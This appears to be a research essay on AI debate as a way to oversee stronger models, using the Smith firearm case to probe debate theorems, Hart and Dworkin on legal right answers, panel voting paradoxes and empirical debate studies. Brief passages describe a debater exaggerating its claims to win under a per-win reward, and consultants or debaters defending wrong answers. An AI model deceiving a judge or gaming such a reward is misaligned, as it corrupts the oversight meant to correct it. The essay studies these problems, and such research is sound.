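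These guarantees hold for each question separately. If Alice is right and has an argument within the sensitivity limit that she can answer at every step, she wins whatever Bob does. If she is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing her, whatever her strategy. Honesty is then a dominant strategy for both, meaning it is best whatever the other does, so neither has to adapt to the other the way Bob does in prover-estimator debate.

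The limit on sensitivity still excludes some true answers. Li and colleagues defend it as a natural restriction, since one should distrust any argument that combines imprecise human judgments and fails if one of them is off. They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using the answers without seeing how they are reached. When every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together must ask the box on the order of ρᵈ questions. If they ask many fewer, some other set of human answers would reverse the conclusion while probably differing only on questions they never asked.

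This bound also applies to doubly-efficient debate. The judge asks only one question, but Bob has to work through the whole argument to know which one. Li and colleagues think a better protocol would need to use something about how people judge, but they find it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment. A court's published reasons partly show how it decides, but nobody can run them as a program.

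### Nine considerations in *Smith*

The justices in *Smith* did not count arguments, but a count shows why sensitivity is higher in a close case. Suppose both sides agree on nine equally weighted considerations, including dictionary definitions, ordinary speech and the neighbouring subsection, § 924(d), and the reading that most of them favour wins. If Alice says that six favour O'Connor's reading, she must be wrong about at least two of them for the result to be reversed. The six can form three separate pairs, so the sensitivity is 3. If she says that five favour it, an error about any one of them could reverse the result, so the sensitivity is 5.

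| What Alice claims | Errors needed to reverse it | Sensitivity | Cost at depth two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of nine favour the reading | 2 | 6/2 = 3 | 3² = 9 |
| Five of nine favour the reading | 1 | 5/1 = 5 | 5² = 25 |
| The reading needs a chain of all nine | 1 | 9/1 = 9 | 9² = 81 |

The last column shows the case where each consideration breaks into nine smaller ones with the same pattern, which makes 81 questions at the bottom. Under the guarantee, a 95% chance of exposing a false conclusion requires 26 debates when Alice claims six, 74 when she claims five, and 242 for the chain. For the chain, the judge would do better to answer all 81 questions.

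Li and colleagues do not discuss legal disputes, so this example is an inference from their rules. Suppose that four considerations clearly favour O'Connor, four clearly favour Scalia, and lawyers disagree about which side the ninth, § 924(d), favours. Each side can then sincerely claim five of the nine. If the limit on sensitivity is 4, Alice loses whichever reading she defends, so the protocol establishes neither, and her loss would not show that the other reading is right.

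She might do better by exaggerating. If she defends O'Connor's reading and claims six considerations, the sensitivity falls to 3 and Bob can no longer object. One of her six claims is false even if § 924(d) supports her, but in a single-round debate Bob picks that claim only a sixth of the time. Repeating the debate would expose her. But if she is trained with a reward for each win, exaggeration would win five times in six and honesty would never win. This does not contradict the theorem, which makes honesty a winning strategy only when an honest argument within the limit exists.

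Raising the limit to 5 would let both honest arguments through. The outcome would then depend on whether § 924(d) supports O'Connor, so whoever answers that question would in effect decide the case.

Legal rules for close cases could help. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule of lenity required at least seven of the nine considerations to support O'Connor's reading. Smith's lawyers could argue that four support Scalia's, leaving at most five for hers. At least two of those four would have to be wrong for her to reach seven, so their argument has a sensitivity of only 4/2 = 2. But the majority denied that the statute was ambiguous enough for lenity to apply, so the two sides would disagree about the combining rule, which the protocol requires them to accept before they begin.

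### Obfuscated, or merely inconclusive?

Arguments from precedent and history can be long enough to hide a mistake. A brief might trace a doctrine through two hundred cases and misdescribe one of them. Two AI debaters could probably read all two hundred, so the honest one would find the misdescribed case and quote it for the judge to check. Finding the error is tedious but requires only reading, whereas factoring RSA-2048 is currently infeasible.

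A long argument can also be weak when nobody has hidden anything. If a historical argument has twenty steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 36%. Bob could report that probability without accusing Alice of an error. He would have more trouble if the steps were not independent, for example if ten courts followed one early decision and a debater counted all eleven decisions as separate authorities. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge, given three pieces of evidence, could tell if they were independent, but leave the question open.

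*Watson*, the later case about receiving a gun in exchange for drugs, provides a real count of nine, because nine appeals courts had ruled on the question and split five to four. A debater who claimed that most of them called this "using" the gun would have been right, and anyone could have checked all nine rulings. Her argument would still have had a sensitivity of 5, and the justices then unanimously held that this was not "using" the gun. The count contained no hidden error, but it did not settle what the statute meant.

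One way to tell an obfuscated argument from an inconclusive one is to imagine that both debaters have unlimited computing power. They could factor RSA-2048 at once, and the liar would lose. It is much less clear that they would agree about § 924(d). If *Smith* has a right answer that enough thought would reveal, then either O'Connor or Scalia made a mistake that the other could not demonstrate, and their dispute has something in common with obfuscation. If it has no right answer, there is no such mistake, but a judge would hear the same two careful arguments either way.

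## What could count as the correct reading

Philosophers of law have argued since the 1950s about whether a case like *Smith* has a right answer. The best-known positions are those of Ronald Dworkin, who thought such cases do have one, and H. L. A. Hart, who thought the law sometimes leaves the judge to choose. An AI debate about *Smith* could therefore help the judge find the right answer if Dworkin is correct, but could only help her choose well if Hart is.

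### Hart: a settled core and an open margin

In a 1958 passage that Harvard's *Legal Theory* reproduces, Hart wrote that a general word needs "a core of settled meaning", surrounded by debatable cases. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle or a toy car may not be. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart called this feature of rules their open texture.

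Hart's best argument is more about what lawmakers want than about what words mean. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. A council that bans vehicles from a park has decided that quiet there matters more than driving through it. If no councillor thought of electric toy cars, the council has not decided whether quiet matters more than a child's fun. A later official has to decide that, and in doing so settles what "vehicle" means in this rule. Maxims of interpretation can narrow the doubt, but they also use general words that need interpreting. Brian Bix, in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991), reads this as mainly a policy argument for applying rules so that officials keep some discretion.

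A judge exercising discretion asks whether the new case is close enough to the plain one in the respects that matter, given the aims of the rule. Hart thought her conclusion could be perfectly rational and still be "in effect a choice", though he remarked that courts prefer to disguise such choices as discoveries. Firing a gun during a drug deal is a plain case of using it. Offering the gun as payment is similar in that the owner employs it to get what he wants, but nobody is threatened or shot. On Hart's account, O'Connor and Scalia each made a choice about this case, although both wrote as if they were reporting what "uses" already meant.

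Critics attacked both halves of Hart's picture. Lon Fuller challenged the core in his 1958 exchange with Hart, which Schauer (2008) revisits in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller imagined local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would think the rule was meant to cover it. Fuller concluded that the wording of a rule never settles a case by itself.

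Dworkin challenged Hart's account of cases at the margin, accusing Hart's school of confusing two kinds of discretion, as Nino explains in *Dworkin and legal positivism*. A judge who cannot apply a rule mechanically has to use her judgment, but it does not follow that the law leaves her free to decide either way. Principles such as "no one should profit from his own wrong" may still oblige her to reach one result. Hart later conceded part of this. Shapiro quotes him admitting that it was "a serious mistake" not to have stressed that legal principles can count towards a result without dictating it.

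If Hart is right about the margin, an AI debate can still expose bad reasons. One debater can show that the other has misdescribed the plain case or ignored what the rule was for. But both readings of "uses" might withstand such criticism, and the reward would then go to the debater whose reading the judge preferred.

### Dworkin: a right answer that nobody can demonstrate

In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The public is split on whether signing on a Sunday makes a contract sacrilegious, and hardly any legislators had thought about it. Dworkin argues that the case may well have a right answer anyway.

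Dworkin begins with the way lawyers talk. They assume that a contract is either valid or not valid. An opponent could say that there is a third possibility, just as a man who is neither young nor old may be middle-aged. Dworkin agrees that a legal system could work like this, for example by calling contracts signed by teenagers "inchoate" and letting judges choose whether to enforce them. But lawyers use "not valid" as the plain opposite of "valid", and he thinks they need the concept because it leaves judges no such choice. Oxford Law Blogs' *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* (2024) treats this logical argument as an important but preliminary step in his thesis.

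A more popular argument is that if competent lawyers can know all the facts about Tom's contract and still disagree, neither side can be right. Dworkin replies that this argument relies on what he calls the demonstrability thesis, which holds that a claim can be true only if, once people know all the "hard facts", anyone who understands the claim must accept it or be irrational. Hard facts are physical facts and facts about what people do and think. The games that made AI debate look promising end in this kind of demonstration, with the judge seeing the pixel or dividing 49 by 7. Dworkin's defence of right answers in law requires that some claims be true even though nobody can demonstrate them.

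To show that there could be, he describes scholars who discuss David Copperfield as if he were a real person. Under strict rules, they may assert only what Dickens wrote or what follows from it, so the question of whether David had an affair with his friend Steerforth has no answer. Under looser rules, they may assert whatever best explains what Dickens wrote. They can then argue about the affair, because it might better explain how David later behaved. They could not prove it, since no experiment bears on it, but they could give reasons and often agree on which were strong.

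Dworkin imagines a philosopher telling the players that there are no facts about what makes better sense of David. He expects that the philosopher, if he joined in, would soon have opinions about the affair and reasons for them, and would then have trouble explaining why nobody else's reasons could be any good. Some questions would still have no answer, such as whether David had type-A blood. Nothing in the novel makes that more or less likely, and the players would say so.

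Dworkin thinks law resembles the looser game. A legal claim is true if the theory that best justifies the settled law supports it over its opposite. He ranks theories first by fit, roughly how much of the settled law a believer in the theory would have enacted. If two theories fit equally well, he prefers the one that comes closer to the moral rights people actually have. He expects ties in fit to be "so rare as to be exotic" in a legal system with as many settled rules as the American one.

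Dworkin's theory is weakest in its appeal to moral rights. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, says the theory depends on there being right answers to most evaluative questions. A moral sceptic denies that, so for her, two readings that fit equally well remain tied. Someone less sceptical might believe that two ideas of equal respect are incomparable. Dworkin admitted he had not ruled out a successful argument of this kind.

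On his view, one reading of *Smith* would be right, so rewarding the other in an AI debate would be a mistake. But a debater could defend the right reading and lose, and no later discovery would show anyone that this had happened.

### When the same method supports both answers

Some lawyers go further than Hart and doubt that legal rules bind courts at all. Karl Llewellyn, an American legal realist, wrote that rules matter because they help people predict what judges will do, and are otherwise "pretty playthings".

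Sceptics can draw a good argument from how courts handle precedent. A court can avoid following an earlier decision by finding a relevant difference between the two cases, and Hart agreed that nobody could list all the differences that might count. It can also extend a decision by dropping a restriction that the earlier court stated. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, gives an example involving statutes. A court may decide that a scooter is enough like a vehicle to fall under the park rule and fine the rider, or decide that it isn't and let her go. The reasoning has the same structure either way, and if a sound method permits both results, something other than the method must determine which one the court reaches.

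Sceptics also point out that someone makes the final decision about what a law means. The eighteenth-century bishop Hoadly, whom Hart quotes, said that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is the real lawgiver. Once a supreme court has ruled, a critic who calls the ruling wrong doesn't change anyone's rights.

Hart answers by comparing law to cricket. Players can keep score themselves or appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The scorer still has a rule to apply, so if he records a run when the batsman never moved, his ruling is wrong even though it stands. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, the players would have a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". He thinks law is like ordinary cricket, because most people apply most rules to themselves without asking a court.

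That is a strong reply to anyone who says that judges are never bound, but a weaker one to someone who says only that the law often fails to settle a question. Hart himself, discussing doubts about the powers of Parliament, wrote that a question may arise "to which there is no answer—only answers". A moderate sceptic can accept the cricket comparison and say that *Smith* raised such a question. If the sceptic is right, an AI debate about what "uses" means has no correct reading to find. The debaters could still argue about how a particular court would rule, and that question has an answer once the court rules.

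### Candidates for the oracle

The debate theorems assume an oracle, a black box that returns one fixed answer to each simple question. They do not require anyone to settle this philosophical dispute, but anyone applying them to law has to say what determines the oracle's answers.

A single judge is the easiest to consult. She might change her mind from one week to the next, but the debaters could treat her first answer as fixed. However, whatever she said would be correct by definition, so replacing O'Connor with Scalia would reverse the correct reading of "uses". The debaters would be playing what Hart called "scorer's discretion", a game in which players' claims about the score can only be predictions of what the scorer will say.

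Since both opinions appealed to ordinary meaning, one could feasibly survey ordinary speakers instead. In plain cases, they would presumably almost all agree. In marginal cases, on Hart's account, there is no general agreement on whether the word applies, so a survey would probably show a split. The debaters could report the split as a probability, as in doubly-efficient debate, but that would not settle the reading. The survey's wording matters too. People asked whether Smith used his gun to get cocaine might well say yes, while people asked whether a man who once traded a gun has ever "used a firearm" might say no, so the two wordings could give stable but different percentages. A survey today would also sample only current speakers, whose usage may differ from that of people living when Congress passed the law.

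The legislature may have had no intention about the disputed question. If it did, that intention would be a fact about the past, which seems to avoid these problems. In Dworkin's example, few legislators had considered Sunday contracts when they voted, and they are now evenly divided about them. Polling them now would only collect new opinions. Hart's councillors never formed any view about toy cars. Where lawmakers did discuss the exact question, there may be a record that two debaters could quote, but it would help most in disputes that were already fairly easy.

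For Dworkin, the correct reading is the one that an imaginary judge called Hercules would give. Stavropoulos (2017) describes Hercules as the model judge of the theory. He has unlimited skill and patience, and works out which theory best fits and justifies the whole of the law. If Dworkin is right, Hercules gives one stable answer to *Smith*, but nobody can obtain that answer to train debaters to predict it or to check their predictions. If Dworkin is wrong about morality, two such judges who began with different moral theories might never agree, however long they thought.

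The remaining option is a panel of judges, which appeals courts already use. People can consult it, one member's quirks matter less, and a majority vote of an odd number of judges always produces an answer. The difficulty arises when the panel has to answer more than one question.

### Three judges and two conditions

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, explain the problem with an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. A court has to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it, and not otherwise. The three judges think as follows:

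| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | yes | yes | yes |
| Second judge | yes | no | no |
| Third judge | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | **no** |

Every judge is consistent. Two of the three find a valid contract and two find a breach, which together make the defendant liable, yet two say he is not liable. The court therefore reaches opposite results depending on whether it votes on the conditions or on the conclusion, which legal scholars call the doctrinal paradox.

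Now suppose the panel is the oracle in an AI debate. Alice says the defendant is liable and breaks her claim into the two conditions. Bob says the defendant is not liable. Whether Bob disputes the contract or the breach, the panel sides with Alice by two votes to one, so he cannot win. But if anyone had asked the panel directly whether the defendant was liable, it would have agreed with Bob.

Alice did nothing wrong, since her decomposition is the textbook definition of liability and all three judges accept it. In a decomposition, true sub-claims must guarantee a true conclusion. But if "true" means "what most of the panel says", both of her sub-claims are true and the conclusion is false. A limit on sensitivity would not rule this out, because a claim with two conditions has a sensitivity of only 2.

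Doubly-efficient debate avoids the formal contradiction because it defines the right answer as the output of a program that queries the oracle. But one program could query the panel about liability, and another could query it about the two conditions and combine the answers. The theorem would hold for both programs even though they would give opposite results, so whoever wrote the program would have decided the case.

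The gap can be wider still, as in another example from List and Pettit. Three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each employee doubts a different condition, so each condition passes by two votes to one, but all three employees vote against the purchase. If a debate put the conditions to them one at a time, their majority votes would lead to a purchase that all three oppose.

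Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit prove that no rule that counts all members equally and treats every question alike can turn every possible combination of consistent individual views into a complete and consistent group view. The panel could let its vote on liability override its vote on one of the conditions, but it would need a reason to override that vote and not the vote on the other condition.

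List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, describes a case where majorities stay consistent because the members can be lined up so that, on every question, the yes votes are all at one end and the no votes all at the other. The three judges in the contract case cannot be lined up this way. The third is alone in denying the contract, the second is alone in denying the breach, and the first is alone in finding liability, so each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. A panel might line up if a single attitude, such as strictness towards defendants, explained all its votes. There is no obvious reason to expect this when one condition depends on how people form contracts and the other on what the defendant did afterwards.

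When people disagree, doubly-efficient debate chooses judges at random, which only partly helps. If the program draws a new judge for each condition, the chance of two yes answers is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. If it asks a random judge about liability, the chance of a yes is 1/3. Using the same judge for both conditions also gives 1/3, but then each run depends on one judge.

A panel could split this way over the two conditions for the penalty in *Smith*, which are use of the gun and a relation to a drug crime. The paradox requires judges who reject the same conclusion for different reasons, and judges often agree on a result but not on the reasons for it, as Ginsburg and the majority did in *Watson*.

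### Picking the better-supported reading

A defender of debate could object that this standard is too strict, since courts decide hard cases every day without proving that their readings are true. On this view, an AI debate would be useful if it reliably picked the better-supported reading. Dworkin makes the related observation that, in law reports, majority and dissenting judges both argue that their side has, on balance, the better case.

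Calling one reading "better" still requires a standard. Hart's test is whether a new case is close enough to a plain one in relevant respects, and two opposite readings may both pass. Dworkin's test of fit goes further. *Dworkin Does Dallas* (Legal Planet, 2013) explains it through his comparison with a novel that several people write in turn, one chapter each. An author who inherits a romance cannot turn it into science fiction. But more than one next chapter may suit a romance, and Dworkin tells the author to choose the one that makes the whole novel best. The author, or the judge in a debate, must then decide what makes a novel or a legal system good.

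To decide whether O'Connor's or Scalia's reading fits the law better, a judge needs to know how much weight to give the neighbouring subsection relative to ordinary speech. She also needs to know whether a slight advantage is enough in a criminal case, given the rule of lenity. If nobody tells her, she will settle both questions herself, and the debaters will again be trying to predict a single judge.

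The people running the debate could state the weights in advance. For example, they might tell the judge to prefer whichever reading gives "use" the same meaning in more provisions of the statute, and to ignore everything else. Two debaters could argue productively about that, and the judge could check much of what they said. Scalia would object that a standard that ignores ordinary speech decides the case against him before the debate begins.

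A standard this narrow would also leave more questions without an answer. Dworkin noted that the number of unanswerable questions about David Copperfield depends partly on how much Dickens wrote about him. He expected ties in law to be rare because a judge could draw on the whole of a large legal system, as well as political morality. Excluding considerations that the debate's judge cannot check makes ties more likely.

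## Experiments with an answer key

Most researchers have tested debate on questions about short stories, programming problems or settled scientific facts, because these have an answer key. Their judges benefited most reliably when the debaters could show them information they lacked, but in *Smith* every justice could read the whole statute.

### Stories the judge could not read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a text to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who had not read the whole text, saw both arguments and chose an answer. The arguments did not help them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*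 (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

Michael and colleagues had more success a year later with human debaters who could see a story that was hidden from the judge. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. When language models replaced the human debaters and consultants, the figures were 78% and 80%. Judges rated the AI debaters 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with each other's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people. The AI consultants were also much worse than people at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy look safer than it would with more deceptive consultants.

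AI debaters did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges saw a question, two possible answers and a debate of up to 900 words, but not the story the question was about. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. A model judge was right 48% of the time with no help, 54% after consultancy, 76% after debate and 92.5% when it could read the story. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate.

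Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive. They had a model write up to sixteen versions of each argument and used the version that a second model predicted the judge would like best. As the debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Selecting persuasive arguments doesn't require an answer key, but the researchers needed one to discover that persuasiveness made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate with consultants.

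A later study of one-to-one conversations, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), found that arguing for the truth gave language models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders. It suggests that this advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive. Nobody opposed the persuader in these conversations, so the result fits Khan and colleagues' finding for consultancy and does not contradict their finding for debate.

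*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* partly separates the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of the debaters responding to each other. It compares debate with a single consultant and with two consultants, one for each answer, who did not respond to each other. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time after hearing one consultant, 82.2% after hearing two and 82.5% after a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Most of the improvement over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides. Judges were also about as accurate after one round of debate as after two.

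Two features of the experiment by Khan and colleagues matter for law. They warn that their results depend on verified quotations, because without them a lying debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't detect it. They also used only questions for which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the right answer and rated the question unambiguous. This made sense for measuring accuracy, but it excluded anything like a contested reading.

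### When the judge has the whole problem

A debater can help a judge who has not read the story just by showing her the right passage, but if she has read it, the debater has to help her reason about it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests both situations, using weaker models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters chose the consultant's side at random, but this comparison favors debate because it forces some consultants to lie. Debate also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but the results were mixed on tasks without this information gap.

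Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal set out to explain results like these in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A stronger model, the proposer, answered a problem, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer to the judge. In debate, a critic also read the answer, decided whether it agreed, and argued for its own view. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it considered wrong, and the judge could see the whole problem.

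The problems included 976 from programming contests, where a program is correct if it passes a set of tests. The other 120 were visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. An answer is correct only if every square of the grid is right.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For "correct", precision is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge calls correct. If 70 of 100 answers are right and a judge approves all of them, the judge's accuracy is 70%, but the macro-F1 is only 41% because the F1 for "incorrect" is zero. This penalty for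 approving everything matters because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer.

Debate helped three of the five pairs of models:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
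| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns give the share of cases in which the judge worked through the problem itself, among reviewed cases where it reached the right verdict.

The three successful pairs improved mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. The rate of false approvals fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected right answers about as often as before. Reducing false approvals is more useful than reducing false rejections if the verdicts become rewards in training.

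### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, where the judge's skill is its score after seeing only the problem and the answer. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse than the judge. In the pair with the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, the critic was only 0.7 points better. In the successful pairs, the critic was clearly better, and after hearing it the judge scored within three points of the critic's own score.

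Elasky and colleagues found that, in all five pairs, checking an answer was easier for models than producing one, which is the hope behind much of scalable oversight. This would be a simpler explanation of why debate helps, but it cannot explain why debate helped only three of the pairs.

The other condition is that the judge checks what the critic says. If a critic claims that a program crashes on an empty list, one judge might trace the program on that input, while another might merely note the concern and weigh it against the proposer's confidence. The judges in the two unsuccessful pairs behaved more like the second judge. They often checked answers themselves when they heard only the proposer, but did so less once a critic joined.

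Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pair, so the experiment cannot show whether one would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues also acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The size of the benefit also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the first Qwen pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 because the judge did better under consultancy.

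Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Judges benefited from one independent objection that they could check. On the code problems, a second consultant helped less than the critic, so having more to read does not alone explain the benefit there.

Elasky and colleagues suggest a procedure of one answer, one critique and one verdict, which uses fewer resources and is much shorter than the many-turn debates of the original theorem. They leave open whether rebuttals are useful during training, which they did not test.

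In a side project, debate transcripts exposed mistakes in an answer key. On another programming benchmark, some tests did not match the written description of the task. A programmer can correct such a key by comparing the tests with the description. If a debate about *Smith* convinced someone that the key should read "no", they would have no similar description to check it against, because the two sides disagree about the statute itself.

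### Judges who have already made up their minds

A judge usually comes to a public controversy with an opinion. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged 121 claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Experts had labelled each claim true or false after checking it against scientific articles. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could ask them questions.

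Overall, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. With consultancy, sceptics improved by five points, while people with mainstream views got worse by more than seven. The 15.2% gain that the abstract reports for the mainstream group is the gap between their final accuracy after debate, 71.1%, and after consultancy, 55.9%. About half of that gap exists because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

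Much of that harm occurred when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of such judges kept it. An opposing debater seems to protect judges from being talked out of a correct belief. Judges with mainstream views switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

These claims were controversial among the public, but experts could still label each one by consulting published research. A contested reading is a harder case because the experts who would write the labels disagree with each other.

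Carro and colleagues gave judges' opinions an even larger role in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and chose topics that few of them would know much about, including supersonic aircraft. For each topic, they wrote pairs of specific statements, one true and one false. Someone who believes supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, will probably also choose the false statement about American policy towards them in the 1970s. About half the participants began with the right general belief and half with the wrong one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements in three turns of at most 100 words each.

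Participants chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy produced no gain. Guessing between the two statements would be right half the time, so the debate group started well below chance and finished less than eight points above it. Because the consultancy group started at about 51%, some of the difference in improvement may reflect where the two groups began.

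Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned about the topic or only the answer to one question. They asked another group about a related statement that the debaters had not discussed. This group was right 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as the people who answered the debated question, but its result was not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

Participants' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. Among those who had watched a debate and were at least 75% confident in their answer, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all participants in the same sample. A person using debate for advice could therefore benefit from ignoring verdicts she is unsure about. Khan and colleagues found something similar with hidden stories, where human judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident.

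Models were less consistent as judges. Most already knew the facts, so they had little to gain. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold the wrong general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. These models had instructions to answer from the assigned belief but also to revise it if they heard strong reasons, so the changes may partly show how each model handled that conflict.

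Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less well when it has to overturn a belief. That would explain why people benefited more than models did, even though the debaters had no document hidden from the judge. A person new to a topic learns facts from a debate about it, while a model that already has the facts has to be persuaded to change its answer. O'Connor and Scalia were more like the model, since each knew the other's evidence and rejected the conclusion drawn from it.

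The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them. Most were simple matters of fact that did not require judges to combine several kinds of evidence.

### Panels of judges

Appeals courts use panels, and Carro and colleagues tested whether groups make better judges of a debate. They combined several human participants' answers by majority vote, and the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards, the best result in the human experiments. The researchers calculated both results from answers participants had already given, without any group discussion.

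Discussing the debate did not further improve people's accuracy. In another condition, groups of two to four participants talked for three to ten minutes after the debate, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The accuracy of participants who discussed the debate with two language models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

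Discussion between models could make their answers less accurate. Carro and colleagues formed panels from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructing some copies to start with the right general belief and others with the wrong one. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The loss came from panels where most members had started with the right belief. Those panels' accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

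Judges tended to give in to the majority, and those in the minority did so more often when they were right. In three-member panels of identical models, minority judges abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. In seven-member panels, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Minority judges with the right answer gave in more often despite having reported greater confidence before the discussion. However, in the three-member panels, the difference between the two rates was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the confidence of both sides.

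Panels that mixed five different models showed the opposite pattern. On seven-member panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised the panel's accuracy from 58% to 64%. On three-member panels, this pattern was weaker and could have been due to chance. The judges on mixed panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the benefit might have come from the backgrounds, the models or both. Adding more judges made no reliable difference in any of these panels.

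These results support taking independent votes over requiring judges to agree, but interpreting them requires an answer key. If a panel of models discussed *Smith* and the minority adopted the majority's view, an experimenter without a key could not tell whether the panel had behaved like the identical panels or the mixed ones.

### Legal questions with known answers

Some legal questions have an agreed answer. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used 264 questions about the Japanese Civil Code from the COLIEE competition. Each question gives one or more articles and a statement, and the model must decide whether the statement follows. In one example, Article 9 allows a contract made by an adult under guardianship to be cancelled, except for purchases of daily necessities. The correct answer is that the statement "the guardian may cancel a purchase of daily necessities" does not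 follow.

This is a plain case in Hart's sense because the statement uses the same words as the exception. Lawyers could disagree about a different question, whether a mobile phone is a daily necessity, but its answer would not be in Article 9.

*L-MAD*, short for "legal multi-agent debate", has three copies of a model, each with a different expert persona, discuss the question and then vote or look for a consensus. The copies have no assigned sides, any of them can change position, and there is no judge. Because they are supposed to answer the question together, a good result is only indirect evidence about debate in which opposing sides argue before a judge.

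The discussions raised the scores of two of the four models by nearly eight points over answering alone. Qwen3-30B went from 80.9% to 88.5% with consensus, and Qwen3-8B from 81.6% to 89.4% with voting. They did not help Qwen3-32B, which already scored 89.2% alone. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 71.9% to 64.5% with consensus, because one copy would misread an article and the others would agree.

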